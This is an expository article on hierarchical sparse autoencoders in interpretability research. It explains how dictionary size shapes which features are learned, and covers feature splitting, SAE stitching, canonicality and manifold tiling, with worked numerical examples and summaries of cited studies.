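# Hierarchical sparse autoencoders: finding broad and specific features with dictionaries of growing size

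## Sparse autoencoders and dictionary size

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to analyze the internal states of a larger one. Its input is an activation, the vector of numbers that the larger model computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word) or one image patch. The SAE rewrites this vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Each entry is called a feature (many papers say "latent"), and in good cases a person can identify what activates it, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences, or commas.

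Whoever trains an SAE chooses how many features its dictionary holds, and this number affects what the features represent. A small dictionary may contain one feature for punctuation in general. A larger one trained on the same activations may contain separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, but none for punctuation in general. Both broad and specific features are useful for understanding a model, and hierarchical SAEs are meant to find both with one method.

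### Neurons, directions and superposition

A neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector. Most neurons have no single meaning, which makes the individual neuron a poor unit to study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a LessWrong forum post, GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2.

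The usual explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis: a model represents a property of its input ("is in French", "mentions a dog") as a direction in activation space, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions for whatever properties are present,

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_j a_j \mathbf{w}_j ,$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the direction for property $j$ and $a_j$ is how strongly the input has that property. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that networks get around this limit by using directions that are almost perpendicular, so that they can represent more properties than they have dimensions. This is superposition. It has a cost, interference: when one property is present, several others look slightly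 present too. But if each property is rare, two overlapping ones seldom occur together, and the cost is small. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties occurred often, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the properties were rare, it stored more than two.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three unit vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each represents one property. If only the first property is present, with strength $t$, the activation's projections onto the three vectors are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the strengths of all three properties exactly, even though the activation has only two dimensions. If all three properties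 are present with equal strength, the vectors cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish that activation from one with none of the properties present.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two properties lie along perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both properties, even though there are only two properties for two neurons. It is also uncertain whether every property is a single direction. The survey describes experiments in which days of the week and months lie on circles in two-dimensional subspaces, though the meaning of those circles is disputed. SAEs are built on the assumption that each property is a single direction, and they return a dictionary even if that assumption is false.

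### What an SAE computes

If activations are sparse sums of directions, one can try to find the directions by searching for a set whose sparse sums rebuild the activations. Mathematicians already knew this problem as sparse dictionary learning. In September 2023 Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied SAEs to it, and Bricken and colleagues followed in October. Those papers are now history, but the basic equations have hardly changed, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses nearly the same ones. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ coordinates and a dictionary of $M$ features, the first two equations below are the encoder and the third is the decoder:

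$$s_i = \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i , \qquad \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(s_1, \dots, s_M) , \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

- $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the encoder direction of feature $i$, a vector of $n$ numbers, and $b_i$ is that feature's encoder bias. Together they produce its raw score $s_i$.
- $\sigma$ is a function that turns most of the raw scores into zeros. The simplest choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
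- $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ holds the $M$ feature activations $f_i$: how strongly each feature fires on this input.
- $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector which that feature adds to the reconstruction when it fires.
- $\mathbf{c}$ is a fixed offset, the decoder bias, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction.

The dictionary size $M$ is usually much larger than $n$. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. In general, it is impossible to recover 131,072 numbers from 512, and it becomes feasible here only because nearly all of the numbers are zero. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, gives the intuition that all the text on the internet spans a great many concepts, but one sentence contains few of them.

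Training adjusts the directions and biases to make a two-part loss small, averaged over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})) .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. $S$ is a penalty that grows as the features become less sparse, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to reconstruction error. The 2023 SAEs used the L1 penalty, $S(\mathbf{f}) = \sum_i f_i$, which is the sum of the feature activations. No term in the loss measures whether a feature makes sense to a person, so researchers use sparsity as a proxy and hope that sparse features will be interpretable.

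### One activation through three features

In this invented example, an activation has two coordinates, $\mathbf{x} = (3, 2)$, and a dictionary has three features, with decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0)$ for punctuation, $\mathbf{d}_2 = (0, 1)$ for French text and $\mathbf{d}_3 = (0.6, -0.8)$ for computer code. The input is a punctuation mark in a French sentence, so punctuation is present with strength 3, French with strength 2, and code not at all. To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder directions equal the decoder directions and the decoder bias is zero.

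The raw scores are 3, 2 and $0.6 \times 3 - 0.8 \times 2 = 0.2$. The code feature gets a small positive score even though the input contains no code, because its direction overlaps with the other two. How this interference affects the feature's activation depends on $\sigma$.

| Rule | Feature activations | Reconstruction | Squared error | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, encoder biases 0 | (3, 2, 0.2) | (3.12, 1.84) | 0.04 | 3 |
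| ReLU, encoder biases −0.2 | (2.8, 1.8, 0) | (2.8, 1.8) | 0.08 | 2 |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.5, or TopK with K = 2 | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| TopK with K = 1 | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0) | 4 | 1 |

With an L1 penalty and $\lambda = 0.1$, the first row has a loss of $0.04 + 0.1 \times 5.2 = 0.56$ and the second a loss of $0.08 + 0.1 \times 4.6 = 0.54$. So training favours the second. The false alarm is gone, but both of the correct features now fire too weakly. This is shrinkage, and it is the main defect of L1, which makes large activations expensive as well as numerous ones. (It also needs a guard against cheating: an SAE could halve every feature activation and double every decoder direction, cutting the penalty without changing anything else. Trainers usually prevent this by fixing each $\mathbf{d}_i$ at length 1.)

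Three designs from 2024 control sparsity in other ways.

TopK keeps the $K$ largest scores for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that TopK reconstructs activations better than ReLU with L1 at equal sparsity, and that the gap widens as the dictionary grows.

The main experiments in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) use BatchTopK, which keeps the $B \times K$ largest scores across a batch of $B$ inputs. Complicated inputs can then use more than $K$ features, and simple ones can use fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch.

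JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. Scores above the threshold pass unchanged, and scores below it become zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train it with a penalty on the number of active features. They estimate a gradient for the threshold from scores close to it, because the number of active features changes in jumps and so provides no gradient to train on. Their SAEs reconstructed activations from the model Gemma 2 9B at least as well as TopK SAEs did.

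### How to tell whether a dictionary is any good

Four measurements come up in nearly every SAE paper.

**L0**, shown in the last column of the table above, is the average number of features active per input. A lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. Two dictionaries are hard to compare unless their L0 is about equal, because reconstruction is easier with more active features.

**Variance explained** is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures,

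$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2} ,$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the mean activation and the sums run over many inputs. An SAE that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

**The language-model loss after substitution** measures how well the reconstruction preserves the information the model uses to predict the next token. The experimenter replaces $\mathbf{x}$ with $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ at the chosen layer and measures how much the model's next-token loss rises. Papers often report the fraction of loss recovered, using the loss with the activation set to zero as the baseline. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% with 4,096 features and 94.5% with 131,072. These percentages make the SAE look better than it is, because zeroing a layer can raise the loss drastically. Gao and colleagues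 trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 that recovered 98.2%, but GPT-4's loss with the reconstructions was what one would expect from a model trained with only 10% of its compute.

**Dead features** are dictionary entries that have stopped firing. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their features died. A dead feature gets no gradient from the ordinary loss, so it tends to stay dead. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset such features to point at inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues started each feature's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction and added a second loss that trains dead features to predict the remaining error. These changes reduced the share of dead features to 7% in the 16-million-feature dictionary. A large dictionary can therefore have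 fewer features in use than its size suggests.

None of the four shows whether the features match anything the model represents. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which the true directions were known and the dictionary had as many features as there were directions. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered 7 to 9% of the directions, and almost all of the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

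### Why nobody knows the right size in advance

The number of properties that a model represents is unknown, so the dictionary size can't be set to match it. Training an SAE doesn't reveal the number either, because an SAE fills a dictionary of any size. Shi and colleagues note that the makers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, warn against reading 30 million latents as 30 million features of the model.

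A look at what training does with its budget makes the difficulty clearer. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats it as an allocation problem. Suppose property $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$, and the SAE spends $n_i$ of its $N$ features on it, leaving an error $L_i(n_i)$. The best dictionary then minimises

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

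An extra feature goes wherever it cuts the weighted error most. That may be a rare property with no feature yet or a common property that already has several. So doubling the dictionary's size may not double the number of properties it covers. This idealised model assumes that each feature serves one property and that properties do not overlap. The paper acknowledges that real SAEs break both assumptions, for instance when a specific feature takes over cases from a broad one (absorption).

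Reconstruction error cannot determine the right dictionary size either, because more features make a low error easier to reach. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per input. It could have an entry for every possible activation, so it would reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining any of them.

That leaves usefulness, and here the answer changes with the model and the task. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, taught four language models facts about invented authors. They then tried to make the models forget one author at a time by suppressing the features most specific to that author. Their score, selectivity, is the rise in loss on the facts to forget divided by the rise on the facts to keep. Going from about 4,000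 to 64,000 features raised it from 1.08 to 5.52 in GPT-2 Large and from 3.08 to 6.06 in Llama 3.2 1B. In GPT-2 Small it fell slightly, from 2.34 to 2.03. (All the SAEs used the same penalty settings, which does not guarantee the same L0, so some of the effect may come from sparsity and not from size.)

The effect of dictionary size differs on other tasks. *Less is Enough* (2026) used features of Llama 3.1 8B to generate varied training data and reports that dictionary sizes from $2^{14}$ to $2^{17}$ made little difference. *Med-SegLens* (2026) compared dictionaries for medical image segmentation that were 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activation. It settled on 16 because the smallest dictionary had broad, partly tangled features, and the largest had fragmented features and many dead ones. Gao and colleagues found that their own quality measures generally improved with size, while Bussmann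 and colleagues point to benchmark results in which larger SAEs often did worse on practical tasks.

Part of the trouble is that dictionary size determines both how much of the model the dictionary covers and how specific its features are. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes size as an indirect control over resolution, where a small dictionary has a feature for "cars" and a large one has features for makes and models. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a small dictionary covers roughly as much as an ideal, unlimited one, but with less specific features. If so, finding the correct number of features matters less than it seems, and a small dictionary is a useful summary.

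One could then train SAEs of several sizes and use whichever suits the question. Bussmann and colleagues call this the currently recommended approach but say it takes a lot of compute. According to Shi and colleagues, training Gemma Scope's more than 400 SAEs took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Training the SAEs separately also doesn't show how their features are related. If the small dictionary has a punctuation feature and the large one has a comma feature, neither records that a comma is a punctuation mark. Can a single method learn both features, with the punctuation feature still firing on commas?

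## How features split when a larger dictionary is trained

When a larger dictionary gains a comma feature, training may drop the broader punctuation feature, even though the dictionary has room for both. A small calculation shows why.

Suppose every activation is either $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_1$ or $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_2$, and both occur equally often. Here $\mathbf{p}$ stands for "punctuation", $\mathbf{c}_1$ for "comma" and $\mathbf{c}_2$ for "full stop". The three vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the decoder bias is zero.

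If the dictionary has only one feature, its best direction lies midway between the two activations. Commas and full stops then get the same reconstruction,

$$\mathbf{m} = \mathbf{p} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{c}_1 + \mathbf{c}_2),$$

and the squared error on each is $\lVert \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{c}_1 - \mathbf{c}_2) \rVert^2 = 0.5$. If the dictionary has two features, they can point along $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_1$ and $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_2$, which removes the error.

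| Decoder directions | Squared error | Active features per input | Does a feature fire on both marks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{m}$ | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_1$ and $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_2$ | 0 | 1 | No |
| $\mathbf{p}$, $\mathbf{c}_1$ and $\mathbf{c}_2$ | 0 | 2 | Yes |

With two features, the dictionary no longer has a shared punctuation feature. Punctuation is still a component of both decoder directions, but no single feature fires whenever it is present. Adding a third feature may not restore the shared one, because separate features for $\mathbf{p}$, $\mathbf{c}_1$ and $\mathbf{c}_2$ reconstruct no better than the pair and need two active features per input, which raises the L1 penalty from $1.41\lambda$ to $2\lambda$.

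Researchers call it feature splitting when several specific features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature in a smaller one. Some real cases closely resemble the calculation. In GPT-2 Small, a dictionary of 768 features has one feature for weekdays, while a dictionary of 49,152 has features for Monday, Tuesday and so on, plus a few that cover several days. The weekday feature points close to the mean of the single-day directions, just as $\mathbf{m}$ is the mean of the two activations.

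### From 512 features to 34 million

Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting in 2023, when they compared dictionaries of different sizes for one small language model. Their main example was base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 features had one base64 feature, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three features in the second dictionary, one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third seemed arbitrary until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the fragment "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The larger dictionary had revealed a distinction that the researchers had not thought to look for.

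Split features can also differ in their effect on the model's predictions. The 512-feature dictionary has a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which makes next words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. In the 16,384-feature dictionary, a version for machine learning makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, while a feature for abstract algebra does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". This is some evidence that the model uses the finer distinctions and that the larger dictionary is not dividing the data arbitrarily.

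In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. A San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary split into two features in the next and eleven in the largest. The dictionary sizes overstate the growth in live features, because 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the next and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with only about 12 million live features.

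Not all the added features came from splits. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco features in the two larger dictionaries, but the smallest dictionary had no counterpart to them. They then studied what determines whether a concept gets its own feature, using 100 to 200 names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. This depended mostly on how often the concept appeared in the training text. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features.

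Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. A dictionary can still represent some concepts that lack their own feature by combining other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

Splitting is easier to follow at a smaller scale. One example is a series of dictionaries with 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 features for a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. An online viewer displays the features as trees, in which each feature branches into the features from the next larger dictionary that fire together with it. In the 300-feature dictionary, one feature fires on female names, "she", "her" and "girl", and on rarer words such as "aunt", "queen" and "doll". The 1,000-feature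 dictionary has a close match for this feature, as well as new features for "Sue" and for "Lily" and similar names, but the close match often fails to fire on "Sue" and "Lily". In an ordinary dictionary of 25,000 features for the same model, the closest match fires only on forms of "she".

### How researchers match features across sizes

To say that one feature split into others, a researcher needs a way to match features between dictionaries that trained separately. The cheapest method compares decoder directions. Dictionaries for the same layer share one activation space, so the comparison needs no translation:

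$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}'_j}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{d}'_j \rVert} .$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ comes from one dictionary and $\mathbf{d}'_j$ from the other. Their cosine similarity is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the punctuation example, the shared feature has a similarity of 0.87 with each of the two features that replace it, and those two have a similarity of 0.5 with each other.

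One can also compare when the features fire. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the activations of two features on token $t$, their similarity over a set of tokens $T$ is

$$s_T(a,b) = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} a_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_{t \in T} a_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t \in T} b_t^2}} .$$

Bricken and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between two features' activations twice, once over the tokens where the first feature fires and once over the tokens where the second fires. They kept the larger value and called it masked cosine similarity. Restricting the tokens matters when one feature is much broader than the other. Suppose a punctuation feature fires with strength 1 on 1,000 tokens, and a comma feature fires with strength 1 on 100 of those. Their similarity is $100/\sqrt{1000 \times 100} \approx 0.32$ over all tokens, but 1 over the comma feature's 100 tokens.

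The measure can be misleading for features that fire very rarely or very often. A feature that fires on just one token has a masked similarity of 1 with every other feature active on that token. Bricken and colleagues left out the rarest features and linked features whose masked similarity exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the graph small enough to look at.

A third option is co-activation, the share of the specific feature's active tokens on which the broad feature also fires. It doesn't account for how strongly the two features fire, and a broad feature that fires very often can score high with almost any specific feature by chance.

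The links may not form a tree, whichever measure one uses. Bricken and colleagues traced three features for technical writing through their larger dictionaries and found that features both split and merged from one size to the next, so a specific feature could have several parents.

### Stitching two dictionaries together

Similarity alone can't show whether a feature adds information. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call SAE stitching. It works because a reconstruction is a sum with one term per active feature, so one can add or remove terms without retraining anything. If $L_0$ is the set of features kept from the small dictionary and $L_1$ the set taken from the large one, the stitched reconstruction is

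$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \alpha \mathbf{c}_0 + (1-\alpha)\mathbf{c}_1 + \sum_{i \in L_0} f_{0,i}\,\mathbf{d}_{0,i} + \sum_{j \in L_1} f_{1,j}\,\mathbf{d}_{1,j}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{|L_0|}{|L_0| + |L_1|} .$$

In this formula $\mathbf{c}_0$ and $\mathbf{c}_1$ are the decoder biases of the two dictionaries. They are nearly identical in practice, so their weighting hardly matters.

Starting with the complete small dictionary, the experimenter inserts one feature from the large dictionary and measures the change in mean squared error. If the error falls, the feature supplies something the small dictionary lacked; if it rises, the feature mostly repeats what was already there. In the punctuation example, inserting the comma feature next to the shared feature turns the reconstruction of a comma into $\mathbf{m} + \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}_1$, which counts punctuation twice and so raises the squared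 error from 0.5 to 1.5.

Testing every combination of features would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classified each feature in the large dictionary by its highest decoder cosine similarity with any feature in the small one. They call a feature novel if this similarity is below 0.7 and a reconstruction feature if it is above. Reconstruction features include near-copies as well as refinements. The results below come from inserting the features of a 1,536-feature dictionary for GPT-2 Small into one with 768.

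| Effect of inserting the feature | Novel | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls | 628 | 281 |
| Error rises | 29 | 598 |
| Total | 657 | 879 |

Of the larger dictionary's features, 43% were novel and 57% overlapped with the smaller dictionary. The reported summary figures for larger dictionaries in general are about 35% and 65%. The threshold works well for novel features, 96% of which reduced the error. It works less well for features classed as redundant, because almost a third of them also reduced the error, so there is probably no clean boundary between a new feature and a refined old one.

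The large dictionary's feature for the phrase "make sure" is clearly novel. Its nearest neighbours in the small dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs where this feature fires, the small dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, but the large dictionary's is only 0.29 higher. By contrast, both dictionaries have a feature for the word "with", and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

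Reconstruction features need different treatment because adding them requires removing other features. Leask and colleagues draw a graph that links every pair of features, one from each dictionary, whose similarity exceeds the threshold. They then swap each connected group as a unit, removing its small-dictionary features and adding its large-dictionary ones. For example, a comma feature and a full-stop feature would together replace the shared punctuation feature.

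Inserting the novel features first and then swapping the connected groups converted the 768-feature dictionary step by step into the 12,288-feature one. Insertions raise L0 because they add features that can fire. Swaps almost always lower it, although many make the reconstruction slightly worse. This fits the idea that refining existing features mainly increases sparsity, while novel features add new information.

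Bussmann and Leask collected only the novel features from a series of GPT-2 dictionaries and retrained the decoder. The resulting dictionary of about 40,000 features reconstructed activations better than an ordinary dictionary of 98,304, but the comparison is unfair because its L0 was much higher.

Randomness in training probably doesn't explain most of the novel features. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of the features had a counterpart above the 0.7 threshold. That threshold doesn't carry over to other models, though. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 features, they had to lower it to 0.4 to separate helpful insertions from harmful ones.

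### Is there a canonical dictionary?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE dictionary would contain the model's real units of computation. Leask and colleagues call such units canonical if they are unique (there is only one such set), complete (the set leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members do not break down into smaller parts). Stitching gives evidence that at least the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, because novel features in larger ones supply information that they lack.

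Their case against atomicity starts from the large-dictionary features that resemble several small-dictionary features at once. Imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, but two of them have to fire. A dictionary with nine features can have one for "blue square", one for "red triangle" and so on, and then only one has to fire. The sparsity penalty therefore rewards the nine combinations, even though they contain no information that the six lack. (Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a large one, and it broke an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany".)

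If they are right, a larger dictionary fills gaps but also merges more concepts that the model may represent separately. They conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features. Their evidence comes from two fairly small language models and does not include dictionaries with millions of features.

### A defect or a sign of hierarchy?

Bricken and colleagues view a small dictionary as a summary of a larger one. This assumes that the model's specific features form tight clusters, and that each broad feature in the small dictionary represents one cluster. The features in a cluster have similar directions because they have similar effects on the output. If so, features that split from the same parent would belong together, and comparing dictionaries of different sizes would reveal the model's own hierarchy.

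On the opposite view, the model represents punctuation and commas with separate directions, and the SAE fuses them because activating one feature is sparser than activating two. If so, the specific features are artefacts and losing the broad one is a defect. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) argues that this kind of splitting, such as a "math" feature splitting into "algebra" and "geometry", is not robust.

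The punctuation example is compatible with both views. Its activations contain $\mathbf{p}$ by construction, but an SAE receives only two vectors at an angle of 60 degrees. Two unrelated properties whose directions lay 60 degrees apart would produce the same data and so the same dictionaries. To tell the cases apart, we would need inputs where $\mathbf{p}$ varies independently of the two marks, or evidence that later layers of the model use $\mathbf{p}$ on its own.

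We can therefore infer little about the model from the absence of a broad feature in the dictionary. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) similarly argues that splitting is not evidence against neural networks encoding hierarchies. Dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so splitting would occur whether or not the networks encode them.

The strongest challenge to this account comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), who argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that broad features should survive in large dictionaries if training allows enough features to fire. They assume that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of atomic directions, and prove that under certain conditions a dictionary too small to hold all the directions approximately recovers the most common ones. Larger dictionaries should then keep these directions and add rarer ones.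 They extend the result to hierarchies in which a parent is present whenever one of its children is.

This is consistent with the punctuation example losing its parent, because the two cases rest on different assumptions. In the example, $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}_1$ always occur with equal strength, so one direction can represent both. Peng and colleagues assume that the strengths of parent and child vary separately. An activation might then be $3\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_1$ on one input and $\mathbf{p}+3\mathbf{c}_1$ on another, and no single direction can reconstruct both activations. The SAE needs two active features, and their theory assumes it can use both.

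They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 73% of the decoder directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary. This is compatible with the many novel features that Leask and colleagues found, because a larger dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's features while most of its own are new.

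The matching criterion is generous, however. Peng and colleagues count two directions as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, so a feature that has split can still count as persistent. In the punctuation example, the shared feature has a similarity of 0.87 with the comma feature that replaces it. Their second test, which requires a correlation of at least 0.7 between activations, is stricter. If a rare parent splits evenly into $n$ children that fire as strongly as it did, its correlation with each is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is below the threshold when $n$ is three or more. Even by this test, 60% and 66% of the features persisted.

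Their results on hierarchies are more ambiguous. For three sets of labelled examples (word prefixes, places and species), they looked for the feature that best matched each category. On average, the matches at every level of the hierarchy were best in one of the two largest dictionaries. The match for a broad category sometimes got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved. In the 512-feature dictionary for Gemini's embedding model, a feature for the prefix "a" fired on 96% of the examples with "ab" and 88% of those with "ap". In the 2,048-feature dictionary, the figures were 24% and 34%, because those prefixes had their own features. In still larger dictionaries, the broad feature improved again.

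Peng and colleagues predicted this temporary loss, which they call mesoscale splitting. But they also increased the number of active features with dictionary size, from 32 for the smallest dictionaries to 128 for the two largest. When they gave the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, the temporary loss disappeared. They suggest that overly tight sparsity may be the main cause of splitting. If so, dictionary size is only part of the explanation, and comparisons at a fixed low L0 make splitting look more inevitable than it is. This has yet to be tested on the activations of individual tokens, where most of the examples of splitting come from.

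### New concepts or finer slices of one concept?

Splitting should eventually stop if a model represents a limited number of separate properties, and in a toy setting it can. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes SAEs for small networks trained on three simple logical tasks, so that the number of meaningful features had a known limit. With a suitable L1 penalty, the number of features in use levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty ten times weaker, it kept growing at every size tested. Peng and colleagues instead attribute splitting to too much sparsity, but the two findings rest on different measurements. A weak penalty lets superfluous features accumulate, while very tight sparsity can displace the broader parent feature.

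Properties such as temperature, age and colour vary continuously, and a model may represent their values along a curve or surface, which researchers call a manifold. An SAE can cover a manifold with a few features whose weighted sums reach every point on it, or it can tile the manifold with features that each cover a small stretch. When an SAE tiles a manifold, larger dictionaries can keep splitting the features, because any stretch can be divided again.

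The allocation model in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* shows what this could cost. If every property is discrete, one feature is enough for each, so a dictionary of $N$ features covers the $N$ most common properties. This agrees with the link between frequency and coverage that Templeton and colleagues found. With manifolds, coverage can grow more slowly. Suppose the $i$-th most common property has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and $n$ features reduce the loss on any one property in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. The number of properties $D(N)$ with at least one feature then grows as

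$$D(N) \propto \begin{cases} N & \text{if } \alpha < \beta, \\ N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} & \text{if } \beta < \alpha. \end{cases}$$

In the second case, most of the added features go to common manifolds. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large covers only about five times as many properties. In another simulation in the paper, where only the most common property is a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features covers just 3 million properties.

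Trained SAEs did tile a circle of fixed radius. The loss kept falling as the SAE divided the circle into shorter arcs, and it levelled off only after dozens of features. On high-dimensional spheres, it was still falling at 10,000 features. These data are artificial because every point is the same distance from the origin, as if the property always had the same strength. When the researchers let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the gains stopped at about two features per dimension, one for each sign. They consider varying strength more realistic, which makes this result the best reason to think that tiling may not use up most of a large dictionary.

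The paper does not settle whether heavy tiling occurs in real dictionaries. Such tiling should produce many features with nearly identical decoder directions, but the researchers found few of these in Gemma Scope. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 features with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one they inspected, the neighbours were all dead. An SAE for an image model had many more near-duplicates, which could be tiles or redundant copies.

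In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) showed that Llama 3.1 8B represents age, temperature, colour and days of the week along curved shapes, and that moving an activation along such a shape changes the model's output smoothly. The SAEs they examined divided some parts of these shapes more finely than necessary and had several redundant features for other parts, rather than covering the shapes with a compact group of features or tiling them neatly. They call this dilution.

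In synthetic data with known manifolds, a compact group of features covered each manifold best at intermediate sparsity. When fewer features were active, the SAE broke the manifolds into pieces, and when more were active, redundant features fired together.

This makes it harder to infer a hierarchy from splitting. When a temperature feature splits into "cold", "mild" and "hot", the new features may only be intervals on a continuous scale, with boundaries that would change with the size of the dictionary. The split looks just like that of a punctuation feature into "comma" and "full stop", which are separate categories. Bhalla and colleagues therefore recommend searching for groups of features that fire together or exclude one another, and interpreting each group as a unit.

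## How specific features take over cases from broad ones

When a dictionary grows, a broad feature may remain but stop firing on some of the inputs it used to cover, because a more specific feature now covers them. Chanin and colleagues named this effect "feature absorption". For instance, if a punctuation feature fires on every mark except commas, a separate comma feature probably covers those instead.

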